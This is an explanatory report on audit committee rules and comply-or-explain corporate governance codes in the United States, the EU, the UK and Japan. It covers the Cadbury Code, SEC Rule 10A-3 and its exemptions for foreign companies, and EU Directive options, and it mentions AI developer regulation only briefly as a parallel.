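# Mandatory audit committee rules and comply-or-explain codes: the United States, the EU, the UK and Japan, and what they suggest for frontier AI developers

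## Audit committees, legal mandates and comply-or-explain codes

A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange publishes annual accounts, which its managers prepare and an outside audit firm checks. An audit committee is a small group of directors, or an equivalent body, that oversees the company's financial reporting and its auditor. In every large stock market, listed companies are expected to have one.

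The legal force of that expectation differs by country. Some countries use a mandate, a rule that companies must follow or face a legal or listing penalty. Others put a recommendation in a code and let a company decline to follow it if the company publishes its reasons. This is called comply or explain, and a company's disclosed decision not to follow a recommendation is called a departure. Most countries combine the two approaches. Lawmakers face a similar choice over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can require a safeguard, or recommend it and ask any company that does without it to publish its reasons.

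### What an audit committee does in a year

The audit committee's work each year follows the audit, which begins with the choice of auditor. The *Corporate Governance Factbook 2025* (OECD, 2025) compares the rules of 52 jurisdictions. According to its chapter *The board of directors*, shareholders appoint or approve the auditor in 47 of them, and in 41 of those 47 the audit committee must recommend candidates. In a few countries, including the United States, directors can hire the auditor without a shareholder vote.

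The audit plan sets out what the auditors will examine and how closely. All but three jurisdictions require or recommend that the audit committee review it. In 26 jurisdictions the committee also has a role in setting the fee, which matters because a firm that has bid too low may be tempted to cut corners.

When the draft accounts are ready, the audit committee's members go through them with the finance director and the auditors before the full board approves them. The arguments are mostly about matters of judgement, such as whether a large customer will pay or how much profit from a five-year contract belongs in the second year. The audit committee should also meet the auditors without executives present, and the British Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) recommended doing so at least once a year.

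The committee also hears complaints. An auditor who disagrees with management can go to it, as can the finance director, the head of internal audit (the company's own checking staff) and, in some countries, any employee who suspects that the accounts are wrong. The Cadbury Committee listed the powers an audit committee needs to follow up a complaint: explicit authority to investigate, full access to information, and outside professional advice. The OECD counts 42 jurisdictions where the committee also has a role in overseeing risk management, which can extend its work well beyond the accounts.

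### Why the members should be independent

Auditors act for the shareholders but work day to day with the managers. The Cadbury Committee noted that shareholders formally appoint the auditors but have no effective say in negotiating the audit and no direct link with the people who carry it out. The Committee could see no practicable way of creating such a link. Audit firms compete for clients, partly on price, and managers are likely to have a clear view of the figures they would like to publish. An auditor who refuses to accept those figures may lose the client.

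An audit committee gives the auditor someone other than the managers to turn to. This helps only if the committee's members do not also depend on the managers. A director who sells services to the company has much the same reason to give way to the managers as the auditor has. This is the reason for demanding independent directors, who have no ties to management or the company that could bias their judgement.

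Countries disagree about which ties compromise a director's independence, so the same person can qualify as independent in one country and not in another. The Cadbury Committee excluded anyone with a business or other relationship that could materially interfere with independent judgement, and left each board to apply the test to its own members. Many countries now use numerical limits. The OECD found that the shareholding at which an investor counts as "substantial", and so as a threat to a director's independence, ranges from 1% to 50%. Nearly two-thirds of jurisdictions also set a maximum tenure for independent directors, of between 3 and 12 years.

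Independent directors know less about the business than the executives do, and they rely on the information that the executives choose to send them. The Cadbury Committee accepted this, and wanted audit committee members to understand the issues well enough to take an active part.

### The Cadbury report and the idea of comply or explain

In May 1991 Britain's Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Access the report* traces the decision to a loss of investor confidence after the wallpaper group Coloroll and Asil Nadir's consortium Polly Peck suddenly collapsed, despite having published apparently healthy accounts. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's companies broke while the committee was at work, and its report received far more attention than Cadbury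 had expected.

The Cadbury Report, published in December 1992, contained a three-page Code of Best Practice. One item in the code was an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors (directors with no management job). The report also recommended that a majority of them be independent. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, notes that the Cadbury Code is widely seen as the first comply-or-explain code.

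Companies did not have to follow the code, but the London Stock Exchange intended to require every listed company registered in the UK to report whether it complied and give reasons for any area in which it did not. A company that omitted this statement would break a listing rule and could face public censure. Comply or explain therefore includes a mandate, but it covers only disclosure.

The Cadbury Committee preferred a comply-or-explain code to a statute because it thought a statute would impose a minimum standard and make boards more likely to comply with the letter than with the spirit. A code could describe best practice and allow for cases such as smaller listed companies that could not yet find enough suitable directors. The Committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back the code.

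The Cadbury Committee's own evidence on audit committees is in tension with the point about letter and spirit. The best evidence then available that audit committees were useful came largely from the United States, where the New York Stock Exchange had since 1978 required listed companies to have one made up solely of independent directors. The Cadbury Committee reported that American audit committees had proved their worth even where companies had set them up mainly to meet this requirement. It cited a 1989 study in which 97% of major American corporations had one. In 1992, about two-thirds of the 250 largest British listed companies did. The samples differ, so the gap is only a rough guide.

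Under comply or explain, investors judge a company's explanation for departing from the code. They can accept it, press the board to change course, vote against directors or sell their shares. The Cadbury Committee called this "market-based regulation". It can work only under three conditions.

The company's statement has to be true. The Cadbury Committee wanted auditors to review it before publication, but only for items they could verify objectively, such as the existence of an audit committee. The auditors had to report a departure only if they found that the company had not properly disclosed it, and they did not have to certify the statement.

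A company's reason for departing from the code has to be informative. Companies were to address each departure individually, but the Cadbury Committee set no test for what a good reason contains. A company could write "The board considers its present arrangements appropriate", and an investor would learn nothing from it. An explanation like this, which could appear unchanged in another company's report, is boilerplate, and researchers have since measured how common such explanations are.

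Finally, someone has to read the explanation and be able to act on it. The Cadbury Committee looked mainly to institutional investors to do this, such as pension funds and insurers, which by then owned most shares in quoted companies. It recognised that much depended on whether they would press for change or sell their shares. If a founder holds most of the votes, other shareholders can protest or sell but cannot outvote the founder, and a company with no outside shareholders has none to read the explanation or act on it.

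### The logic of a mandate

Under a mandate, lawmakers or an exchange set one rule for every company in scope, and a company may not depart from it, however good its reasons. The breach itself triggers the penalty, so enforcement does not depend on investors reading company reports. This protects people who play little part in enforcing comply-or-explain codes, such as small shareholders who never open an annual report, lenders, and employees whose pensions depend on the company's survival.

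Mandatory rules burden companies that they fit badly. Rule-makers can spare these companies only by foreseeing their circumstances and writing an exception. In the United States, for example, a listed company does not need a majority of independent directors on its board if one person or group holds more than half of the votes. Under a comply-or-explain code, a company in an unusual position can depart from a provision and publicly explain why.

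Neither a legal mandate nor a comply-or-explain code ensures that an audit committee does its work well. A company can satisfy both with three formally independent members who ask no questions. The Cadbury Committee warned that structures and rules alone could not raise standards.

### Most countries use both

All 52 jurisdictions in the *Factbook* require or recommend an audit committee. According to a country note by the OECD (2025), 45 require one by law, regulation or listing rule, and 7 recommend one in a code. The OECD puts the United Kingdom in the second group, although binding UK rules also set minimum requirements. Thirty-one jurisdictions require at least a majority of the committee's members to be independent, and 9 of these require all members to be independent. Another 12 recommend at least an independent majority.

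Most jurisdictions with a binding rule on audit committees also have a non-binding corporate governance code. The OECD classified each country's code as a whole and found that 83% of jurisdictions, or 43 of 52, use comply or explain or something close to it. Six mix binding and voluntary provisions, and only China, India and the United States rely on binding rules throughout. Since 45 jurisdictions have a binding rule on audit committees, at least 36 must have both.

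The law usually sets a minimum, and a code recommends more. French law, for instance, requires an audit committee, while a French code recommends that two-thirds of its members be independent. Code recommendations can also become law. Mexico wrote a minimum set of practices from its voluntary code into its securities law in 2005, as the OECD's *The corporate governance and institutional framework* (2023) describes, and stock exchange rules there require companies to disclose how far they follow the code.

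Some countries require more disclosure than a standard comply-or-explain code. In Malaysia, a company that does not apply a practice must explain the departure and disclose an alternative that achieves the intended outcome. South African companies must explain how their practices support the code's principles even when they follow the code.

### Five questions for any system

Calling a rule "mandatory" or "voluntary" leaves out much of this variety. Five questions bring it out, and they can be tested on an invented company, Halden. Its audit committee has two independent members and a third who is a partner in a consulting firm that Halden pays for advice.

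1. **Who is bound?** The answer may turn on where a company has its listing, where it is registered or how large it is. In Australia the recommendation that an independent director chair the committee becomes a requirement for the top 300 listed companies. Halden might be bound there one year and free the next.

2. **What is required?** A rule may cover the committee's existence, its tasks, its size or its members' independence. Finnish and Swedish law fixes the tasks but lets the full board carry them out, so Halden could do without a separate committee.

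3. **Is departure allowed?** If it is, the terms matter. Halden may have to give a reason, or, as in Malaysia, a reason and a substitute.

4. **Who checks?** It may be the auditor, the exchange, a regulator or only the shareholders. In 73% of jurisdictions some institution publishes a national report on how companies follow the code, by the OECD's count, up from 59% in 2014. Such a report can show how many companies have committees like Halden's without anyone having tested Halden's reasons.

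5. **What follows a breach?** Under a mandate, the consultant's seat is itself the breach. Under comply or explain, the breach is failing to disclose and explain that seat.

The OECD's entries for the end of 2024 give Halden a different position in different countries, with the same three people in the room.

| Country | Independent members expected | Source of the expectation | Halden's position |
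|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All | Law and listing rules | Breach |
| United Kingdom | All | Code | Departure, which it must explain |
| France | Two-thirds | Code | Meets the recommendation |
| Japan, for boards with an audit committee | A majority, counted as outside directors | Law | Meets the requirement |

Answers to the second question can conceal a lot, as Germany shows. The OECD lists 100% for German audit committees, the same figure as for the United States. Germany gets that figure because its committee members come from the supervisory board, which oversees a separate management board, so all of them are independent of the executives. Halden's consultant would count as independent by that measure, despite receiving consulting fees.

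## The United States: a condition of listing, with exceptions for foreign companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 301 backed the New York Stock Exchange's long-standing audit committee requirement with federal law and extended it to foreign companies with American listings.

In Section 301, Congress directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to write a rule for the exchanges to enforce. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, issued in April 2003, created Rule 10A-3, which requires every exchange to refuse to list a company that lacks a qualifying audit committee.

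A foreign private issuer is a non-US company with securities registered in the United States that qualifies for lighter US rules. For example, it does not have to publish quarterly reports or follow the US rules on documents for shareholder meetings. Foreign private issuers also got extra time, until July 31, 2005, to comply with the audit committee rules, and exceptions for cases where their home country's company law conflicted with those rules.

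### What Rule 10A-3 requires

*Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), gives the text of the rule in force in June 2026. The SEC last amended the rule in January 2008, and it contains five requirements.

The longest requirement concerns independence. Every member of the audit committee must sit on the company's board and pass two tests. Under the fee test, a member may not accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, however small, apart from pay for serving as a director. Fixed retirement pay for past service is allowed if it does not depend on further service.

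The fee test also covers indirect payments. These include fees to a member's spouse and fees to a firm in which the member is a partner, if the firm provides accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services. At Halden, the invented company from the previous section, the consultant cannot serve on the audit committee because Halden pays the consultant's firm, even if the fee is tiny and a colleague does all the work. A partner is exempt only if they are a limited or otherwise passive partner with no active role in serving Halden.

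Under the affiliation test, an audit committee member may not be an "affiliated person" of the company, meaning someone who controls it, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it. Control means the power to direct the company's management and policies. A person who owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares and is not an executive officer does not count as controlling the company. Above 10%, there is no presumption either way, and whether the person has control depends on the facts.

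The other requirements concern what the committee can do:

- It must be directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the outside auditor, and for settling disagreements between the auditor and management. The auditor reports to the committee.
- It must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously.
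- It must have the authority to hire its own lawyers and other advisers.
- The company must fund the auditor, the advisers and the committee's ordinary expenses, and the committee determines how much is appropriate.

The funding requirement matters because, without it, managers who could not stop a committee from hiring an investigator could still refuse to pay the bill.

A company listing for the first time needs one independent audit committee member at the start, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year.

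The sanction for a breach is delisting, after the exchange has given the company an opportunity to cure the defect. Rule 10A-3 sets no time limit for the cure. The company must notify the exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a material breach. If a member loses independence for reasons outside their reasonable control, the exchange may let that member stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever ends sooner. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Final Rules on Audit Committee Standards* recounts the SEC's example of a member whose law firm does no work for the company, which then buys one of the law firm's clients.

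### Countries where someone else chooses the auditor

The American requirement that the committee appoint the auditor could not apply as written in most countries, because shareholders there appoint or approve the auditor. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, reported that the SEC modified its rule partly because European countries had raised this problem, and that US regulators would accept other arrangements as long as executives did not hire or oversee the auditors.

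Three instructions attached to the rule apply that idea. Shareholders who vote on the auditor may continue to do so, but if the company recommends a candidate, the recommendation must come from the audit committee. Where national law forbids the full board to delegate the decision, or limits how much it can delegate, the committee must get whatever role the law permits, such as advising the board. The same applies where a government body or tribunal makes the decision.

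According to the instructions, the American requirement concerns how responsibility is divided between the committee and management. On this reading, shareholders can vote on the audit firm, but having a finance director pick the firm and send its name to them would conflict with the requirement.

### Employees, governments and controlling shareholders

The independence tests caused a different problem, because some countries give board seats to people who are bound to fail the tests. In large German companies, employee representatives hold up to half of the seats on the supervisory board. Rule 10A-3 treats the supervisory board as the board of directors, so its members can form the audit committee. But an employee's salary counts as a compensatory fee, which the independence tests prohibit.

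The SEC wrote exceptions for three kinds of member, all limited to foreign private issuers.

| Member | Test waived | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Fees and affiliation | Is not an executive officer; holds the seat under home-country law or listing rules, the company's governing documents, or a collective bargaining or similar agreement |
| Representative of a foreign government | Affiliation only | The government or its agency is an affiliate of the company; the representative is not an executive officer |
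| Controlling shareholder or other affiliate, or its representative | Affiliation only | Has observer status, with no vote, and does not chair the committee; neither the member nor the affiliate is an executive officer |

The employee exception is the most generous. An employee representative can vote and even chair the committee, and there is no limit on how many members may be employees. A German factory worker can therefore serve on the committee while earning all their income from the company, although Halden's consultant is barred even if only a small part of their income comes from Halden.

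One argument for this is that managers choose their consultants and can drop them, whereas employee representatives are not chosen by management and answer to the workforce. Employees also have good reason to want to know early if the accounts hide a failing business. But they may share management's wish to avoid a write-down that would close a plant. The rule's conditions do not resolve this. They ensure only that the seat has a formal basis outside management's discretion and that no executive fills it, so a company could not appoint a friendly department head and call that person an employee representative.

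The rules treat governments and private controlling shareholders differently, although both fail the same test. Suppose a finance ministry owns 60% of an airline, a family owns 60% of a shipping company, and both companies are foreign private issuers. The ministry's official can be a voting member of the airline's audit committee, but the family's representative can only attend the shipping company's committee without a vote. Auditor independence alone does not easily justify that difference, because a ministry preparing to sell its stake may want flattering accounts as much as a family does. A more likely reason is deference to foreign states, which might not accept an American rule that kept their officials off the audit committees of companies they own.

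The fee test still applies to both representatives. If the ministry's official also advised the airline for a fee, the official could not be a member.

American and foreign companies can both use a narrower exception for directors who sit on the boards of a listed company and its affiliate, such as its parent. These directors may still serve on the audit committee if they receive only ordinary board pay from each company and are otherwise independent of both.

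### Boards of auditors outside the board of directors

Japan presented a more basic problem because its traditional board form has no audit committee. Shareholders instead elect kansayaku, statutory auditors who audit the directors and have no vote on the board. Kansayaku are not directors, so they cannot satisfy a rule that requires every committee member to be one.

The SEC exempts a foreign company's listing from all five audit committee requirements if the company's own oversight body, such as the kansayaku (statutory auditors) in Japan, meets six conditions. The SEC could instead have required Japanese companies to set up an American-style audit committee alongside the kansayaku, which would have left two bodies, with different powers under different laws, overseeing the same auditor.

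Kurohama, a company invented to show how they work, makes machine parts and has its shares listed in Tokyo and New York. Of its four kansayaku, two come from outside the company, one is a former factory manager, and one was Kurohama's finance director until last year.

1. Home-country law or listing rules must expressly require or permit a board of auditors or statutory auditors. Japanese company law does.

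2. The body must be separate from the board of directors, or must combine directors with people who are not directors. None of Kurohama's kansayaku is a director.

3. Management must not elect the body's members, and no executive officer may belong to it. Kurohama's shareholders elect the kansayaku. The directors put the candidates forward, but the condition covers election and leaves nomination alone. The former finance director is acceptable because he has given up his executive post.

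4. Home-country rules must provide standards for the body's independence from the company or its management. Japanese law requires at least half of a board of kansayaku to come from outside the company. The SEC does not prescribe how strict the home standards must be.

5. The body must be responsible for appointing, retaining and overseeing the outside auditor, as far as home-country law permits. Kurohama's shareholders appoint the audit firm, and the kansayaku decide which firm to propose.

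6. The requirements on complaints, advisers and funding apply to the body, again as far as home-country law permits. Kurohama therefore needs a confidential channel for employees' concerns about the accounts, and its kansayaku need the power and the money to hire a lawyer.

Conditions 5 and 6 restore most of the requirements that the exemption removes, so Kurohama still has to give its kansayaku nearly the same powers as an American audit committee. But Japanese standards, rather than the American definition of independence, determine whether each kansayaku can serve. Halden's consultant could sit on such a body if the home country's standards allowed it.

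Condition 5 applies only "as far as home-country law permits", so if national law gave statutory auditors no say in choosing the audit firm, a company could meet the condition by doing very little. The SEC was relying on the foreign legal system to supply an adequate substitute, and the rule includes no procedure for checking, country by country, whether it does.

Condition 2 also affects Japanese companies that reorganise. Japan offers two newer board forms in which the audit body consists entirely of directors, and condition 2, read literally, excludes such a body. A company that replaced its kansayaku with one of these committees would then come back under the American standard, and every committee member would need to pass the ordinary fee and affiliation tests or fit one of the exceptions for individual members.

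The SEC relaxed its rules on who appoints the auditor, whether the overseers must be directors, and whether they may draw a salary or represent the largest shareholder, but none of these exceptions allows an executive officer to sit on the body that oversees the auditor.

### Explanations inside the mandate

If Kurohama relies on the exemption, it must disclose this under paragraph (d) of Rule 10A-3. It must also assess whether, and how, relying on the exemption would materially harm the body's ability to act independently and to meet the rule's other requirements. Companies that file US proxy statements, the documents sent before shareholder meetings, make these disclosures there and in the annual report. Foreign private issuers are exempt from the proxy rules, so investors will find their disclosures in the annual report.

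The duty also applies to employee representatives, government representatives and controlling shareholders' observers. American companies face it too, for instance when they use the extra time for new listings or keep a member who has lost independence for reasons outside the member's control. It does not apply to directors who sit on the boards of two affiliated companies, or to companies whose shareholders choose the auditor.

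This resembles comply or explain, except that the SEC decided in advance which reasons for not complying it would accept. Kurohama already qualifies for an exemption and must provide an explanation as an extra condition of using it, but no explanation would exempt Halden's consultant.

The wording also makes a thin answer easy. A company has to describe *how* its reliance does harm only if it has concluded that there is harm. Kurohama could write:

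> Kurohama relies on the exemption for companies with a board of auditors. It believes this does not materially adversely affect the board's ability to act independently or to satisfy the rule's other requirements.

That covers both points but is boilerplate. An investor would want to know that one of the four people overseeing the audit ran the finance department last year, and whether he takes part in reviewing his own earlier judgements. Paragraph (d) does not specifically require the company to disclose either.

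Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act comes closer to the British model. It directed the SEC to make companies disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, why not. Companies do not have to appoint one. The SEC's definition is demanding. The expert must understand accounting principles and financial statements, be able to judge how those principles apply to estimates and reserves, and have relevant experience, such as preparing or auditing accounts of similar complexity. The expert must also understand internal controls and the work of an audit committee. A company with an expert must name that person and disclose whether they are independent.

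Congress thus used both methods in one statute. It required audit committee members to be independent, but a company without a financial expert on the committee need only explain why. One plausible reason is that the SEC defines independence mostly by facts an exchange can check, such as payments and shareholdings, while expertise is a matter of degree and a small company may struggle to recruit an expert. Companies still face considerable pressure to appoint one, since few boards would want to tell investors that their audit committee has no financial expert.

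The two aims can conflict at Kurohama. Its best candidate for financial expert is probably the former finance director, the member whose independence investors have most reason to doubt.

### The review of who counts as foreign

The exceptions in Rule 10A-3 for foreign boards depend on a company's status as a foreign private issuer. If the SEC narrows that category, companies that fall out of it lose the exceptions, even if the text of Rule 10A-3 stays the same.

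A company organised outside the United States currently qualifies as a foreign private issuer unless two conditions are both met, according to Pinsent Masons' *SEC proposals suggest forthcoming changes for the foreign private issuer regime*. The first is that US residents hold more than half of its voting shares. The second is that it has strong business ties to the country, meaning that most of its executive officers or directors are US citizens or residents, more than half of its assets are there, or its main administration is there.

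In June 2025 the SEC began reviewing its definition of a foreign private issuer by publishing the *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025), which seeks public comment before the agency drafts a rule. The stated purpose is to make the definition better fit the companies that the SEC had intended to benefit. According to Pinsent Masons, in 2003 the foreign companies filing annual reports on the SEC's Form 20-F most commonly came from Canada and the UK. By 2023 the most common place of incorporation was the Cayman Islands, and the most common headquarters location was mainland China. The shares of most foreign private issuers now trade almost entirely in the United States.

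This undermines the assumption behind the lighter rules, which was that a foreign company would face serious regulation at home and trade mainly on its home market. The assumption matters for audit committees as well, because an exemption that substitutes home-country standards for American ones is only as good as those standards and their enforcement.

The concept release contained 69 requests for comment. The options included a lower limit on US shareholders, a minimum share of trading outside the United States, and a listing on a major foreign exchange. The SEC also asked whether it should assess foreign regulation and grant the status only to companies from countries with a robust system.

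Kurohama would probably keep its status under the trading and listing options, because it is listed in Tokyo and presumably does most of its trading there. A Cayman company that trades only on Nasdaq would probably lose it. The review is therefore not aimed mainly at the companies for which the SEC designed the statutory auditor exemption. The outcome for those companies would be harder to predict if the SEC instead assessed each country's regulation.

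A separate change in 2026 suggests how such an assessment might turn out. Since March 18, directors and officers of foreign private issuers have had to report their dealings in the company's shares to the SEC. Pryor Cashman's *Foreign Private Issuers Continue to Encounter Rocky Shores in the U.S* (2026) describes the relief that the SEC granted where home-country reporting rules are substantially similar. The qualifying places are Canada, Chile, the European Economic Area, South Korea, Switzerland and the UK, but not Japan. That decision concerned share dealing and implies nothing about Japanese auditing, though it shows that the SEC can leave a large and closely regulated market off such a list.

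Nasdaq can also now refuse a new listing even if the company meets every stated requirement, under a rule it proposed in December 2025 to keep out shares that look vulnerable to manipulation. According to Pryor Cashman, the factors Nasdaq considers include where the company is located and how much experience its board has with US rules for public companies. A compliant audit committee is therefore necessary for a new applicant but may not be enough.

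The SEC's review of foreign status has moved slowly. By May 2026 the SEC had received more than 90 responses but had proposed no changes to that status. That month it proposed easing several disclosure and audit requirements for listed companies, but largely excluded foreign private issuers pending the review. An SEC agenda dated May 14 lists "Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility Enhancements" as a planned proposal (SEC, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb (2026) gave the target as October, but Jenkins (2026) cautioned in *Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* that such dates are aspirational.

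No proposal on foreign private issuers appears to have followed by early December 2026. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), which also had an October target, came out in November. It would amend Form 20-F, the annual report that companies like Kurohama file, but it does not list Rule 10A-3 or the financial-expert disclosure rule for domestic companies among the provisions to be amended.

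## The European Union: a legal minimum with national options

The SEC designed its rule for American boards and made exceptions for foreign ones, but the EU had to cover several kinds of board. Companies in some member states have a single board, those in others have a supervisory board separate from the managers, and Italian companies traditionally have another body outside the board that checks the directors. The EU's audit committee rule is in a directive, which each member state must carry out through its own national rules, and the directive gives member states many choices.

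Article 41 of *Directive 2006/43/EC* (2006) introduced audit committees into EU law. After the financial crisis, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked how auditors could have given clean reports to banks that then revealed huge losses. In 2014 the EU replaced Article 41 with a stricter provision, Article 39, as part of a wider audit reform. The new rules applied from 17 June 2016, according to the Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022).

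### From one independent member to a majority

Both articles apply to public-interest entities, a legal class of companies subject to stricter EU audit rules. The class covers companies governed by a member state's law whose securities trade on a regulated EU market, as well as banks and insurers, whether or not they are listed. Listing in Paris would not make Kurohama, the Japanese machine-parts maker, a public-interest entity, but its New York listing does bring it under the SEC's rule.

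Member states can add other companies because of their business, size or number of employees. Sixteen of the 28 countries in the Commission's study (the EU's 27 members and Norway) had added or kept extra categories. These were mostly financial, such as pension funds, but Slovakia included its railways and the Netherlands its scientific research institutions. A government can therefore require an audit committee at a company with no listed securities.

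| | Article 41 (2006) | Article 39 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members | At least one | A majority |
| Chair | No independence requirement | Independent |
| Competence in accounting or auditing | The independent member must have it | At least one member, independent or not |
| Knowledge of the company's sector | No requirement | The members as a group must have it |
| Role in choosing the auditor | Recommends a firm | Runs the selection and recommends a firm |
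| Entities without listed securities | Member states could exempt all of them | Member states can exempt only certain types |

The third row shows a requirement that the EU has loosened. The 2006 rules required one committee member to be both independent and competent in accounting. Since 2014, different members can meet these two conditions, so a committee's only accountant may be the company's former finance director, as long as most of the other members are independent.

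The directive does not define independence, either in Article 39 or in its general definitions, so national law determines whether a consulting fee disqualifies a member. Halden breaches the American rule but would satisfy Article 39, even if national law did not count its consultant as independent, provided that someone else chaired the committee and the members had the necessary expertise.

The directive also protects auditors directly by letting companies dismiss them only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement over accounting treatment.

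The membership rules have not changed since 2014. The European Union's consolidated text of 18 March 2026 includes three later directives that amended the 2006 directive, dated December 2022, December 2023 and February 2026. Only the first changed Article 39. It extended the committee's tasks to sustainability reporting and the outside checks on it, and allowed member states to give those tasks to the full board or a separate body.

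### What member states may change

A member state may let the full board do the audit committee's work if a listed company is small or medium-sized or has a low market value, which Hungarian law defines as an average below €100 million. The only safeguard is that an executive who chairs the board may not do so while it acts as the audit committee. Executives can otherwise take part, so a finance director on the board may help oversee the audit of accounts they prepared. None of the SEC's exceptions allowed anything similar.

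Where the audit committee is part of the board, a member state may also permit or require the board itself to perform the committee's functions. This option has no size limit, so it can cover larger companies, and it does not repeat the condition about an executive chair.

Member states may also accept a different body that performs equivalent functions under national rules. The company must then disclose which body performs those functions and who sits on it. The SEC's exemption for boards of auditors has a similar purpose but attaches six conditions, while the EU option leaves everything beyond equivalent functions and disclosure to national law.

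Four types of public-interest entity can be exempt altogether:

- A subsidiary needs no committee of its own if the group meets the main requirements at group level. The people overseeing a bank's audit may then sit at its parent company, perhaps in another country.
- Investment funds can be exempt, both the retail funds known as UCITS and alternative funds.
- So can companies whose only business is to issue securities backed by assets such as loans. They must explain publicly why they consider neither an audit committee nor a board with that role appropriate, which puts a small comply-or-explain rule inside the directive.
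- Banks qualify if their shares are not listed, they have issued only debt securities with a total nominal value below €100 million, and they have published no prospectus.

The most far-reaching option lets a member state waive the requirements for an independent majority and an independent chair if every member of the audit committee also sits on the company's board or supervisory board. Ordinary board committees meet that condition, so the waiver can apply to most companies in a country that uses it. Committee members must still be non-executives, one must understand accounting or auditing, and together they must know the sector. But Halden's consultant could chair the committee, with partners from the same firm in the other two seats.

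There is a case for the waiver where a separate supervisory board already excludes managers, especially if employees hold many of its seats and would fail a strict independence test. But the EU did not limit the waiver to such boards, and it did not keep the 2006 requirement for one independent member as a fallback. In a country that uses the waiver, the EU minimum on independence is therefore lower than before the reform.

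### Italy, the Nordic countries and Poland

An Italian company's audit committee depends on which of three board forms the company has chosen. In the traditional form, shareholders elect a *collegio sindacale*, a board of auditors separate from the board of directors. This body acts as the audit committee and closely resembles Japan's kansayaku. In a two-tier company, the supervisory board acts as the audit committee, and in a one-tier company, a committee of the board does.

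Italy could keep this arrangement without using the option for equivalent bodies, because Article 39 itself permits a stand-alone committee whose members the shareholders appoint. According to the Commission's study, Italy used none of the main options. Members of a *collegio sindacale* have no vote on the board's decisions, which has the advantage that they never review a decision they voted for, but also means they cannot vote to stop one.

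Sweden instead extended the full-board option to every public-interest entity, regardless of size. Finland also lets the full board perform the audit committee's duties, but Finnish law recommends a committee when the scale of the business warrants one and requires one at systemically important banks.

Poland requires a stand-alone committee but exempts cooperative banks and some other institutions. It also exempts entities that stay within two of these three limits for two years running: 17 million złoty in total assets, 34 million złoty in revenue, and 50 employees.

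Use of the outright exemptions varies just as much, with Denmark adopting all of them and Romania none. The study's classifications need some care because its main text puts Poland among the countries where all public-interest entities must have a stand-alone committee, while its country table lists the Polish exceptions.

The study is least helpful on the independence waiver, which determines whether a committee needs any independent members. Its questions covered whether each country required a stand-alone committee, whether smaller companies could give the work to the board, and whether smaller companies were exempt, but not the waiver.

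### The corporate governance statement

National codes add a second layer. Under Article 20 of the EU's Accounting Directive, adopted in 2013, a listed company must publish a corporate governance statement as part of its annual reporting. In it, the company must name the code it applies, identify any parts it departs from and explain why. EU law makes the explanation compulsory but leaves the content of the code to each country.

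Suppose that Halden's home country has written the Article 39 minimum into law, and that its code recommends a fully independent audit committee. If the consultant is an ordinary member, Halden meets the law but departs from the code, so it must explain the consultant's seat in its statement. If the consultant becomes chair, Halden breaks the law, and an explanation does not cure the breach. If the country has used the independence waiver, however, the consultant may lawfully chair the committee, and Halden only has to explain the departure from the code. A country that uses the waiver can therefore turn a legal requirement into a comply-or-explain matter.

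The auditor must give an opinion on whether some parts of the statement, such as the description of internal controls and risk management, are consistent with the accounts and meet the legal requirements. For the rest, including the explanations of departures, the auditor only has to check that the company has provided the information. A boilerplate explanation passes that check. In 2009, researchers who read explanations from across the member states found many of them uninformative.

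Countries also differ in who must publish the statement and what it must contain. Fifteen of the 28 countries in the Commission's study let companies that have listed only bonds or other non-share securities leave out the parts that the auditor checks only for presence, including the reporting of departures. Croatia requires a statement from every public-interest entity. Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Finland had only partly written the auditor's role into national law, and the study found no Czech measure that did so.

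### How audit committees perform

Most of the evidence on how audit committees perform comes from the committees themselves. For its 2022 study, the Commission hired the consultancies Milieu and Europe Economics and the think tank CEPS, which contacted more than 1,750 public-interest entities. Representatives of 138 audit committees took part, a response rate of 8%. They thought the compulsory rotation of audit firms, another part of the 2014 reform, had improved audit quality and auditors' independence. Because so few replied, the sample may well lean towards committees that take the work seriously.

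The European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024) draws on a broader survey. It is the third monitoring report required by EU law and covers 2019 to 2021. The Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB), made up of the national audit authorities, prepared the report. The authorities sent a questionnaire to 1,506 audit committees, and about 60% replied, from 23 member states.

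More than 95% of the committees that replied said they were in charge of the tender for choosing the auditor, up from 87% in the 2018 survey. Of the companies that held a tender, 90% invited at least two firms. But the competition was often narrow. Only 13% made the tender documents public, and 76% did not follow CEAOB's advice to announce the tender so that uninvited firms could bid.

Committees were less active in checking whether the auditor was independent. Two-thirds had received written assurances from the auditor, but only 32% had asked further questions and 24% had held formal discussions about threats to independence. Committees involved in deciding whether the auditor could sell the company other services withheld approval in 2% of cases. That low figure could mean that auditors proposed only acceptable work or that committees rarely objected, and the survey does not show which.

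About 77% of committees had met the auditor more than once with management present, but only 36% had done so without management. The 36% leaves out committees that held exactly one such meeting, so it understates the share that satisfied the Cadbury Committee's standard of one a year.

Asking committees about their own work has limits. The EU caps an auditor's fees for permitted non-audit services at 70% of its average audit fees, and only 1% of committees reported that the auditor had exceeded the cap. The 2022 study, which used fee data, found that 171 of 952 companies with a single audit firm, or 18%, were above the 70% level in 2018. In 2015, before the reform applied, 234 had been above it. By 2018, 147 of these had come down below it, but 84 others had risen above it.

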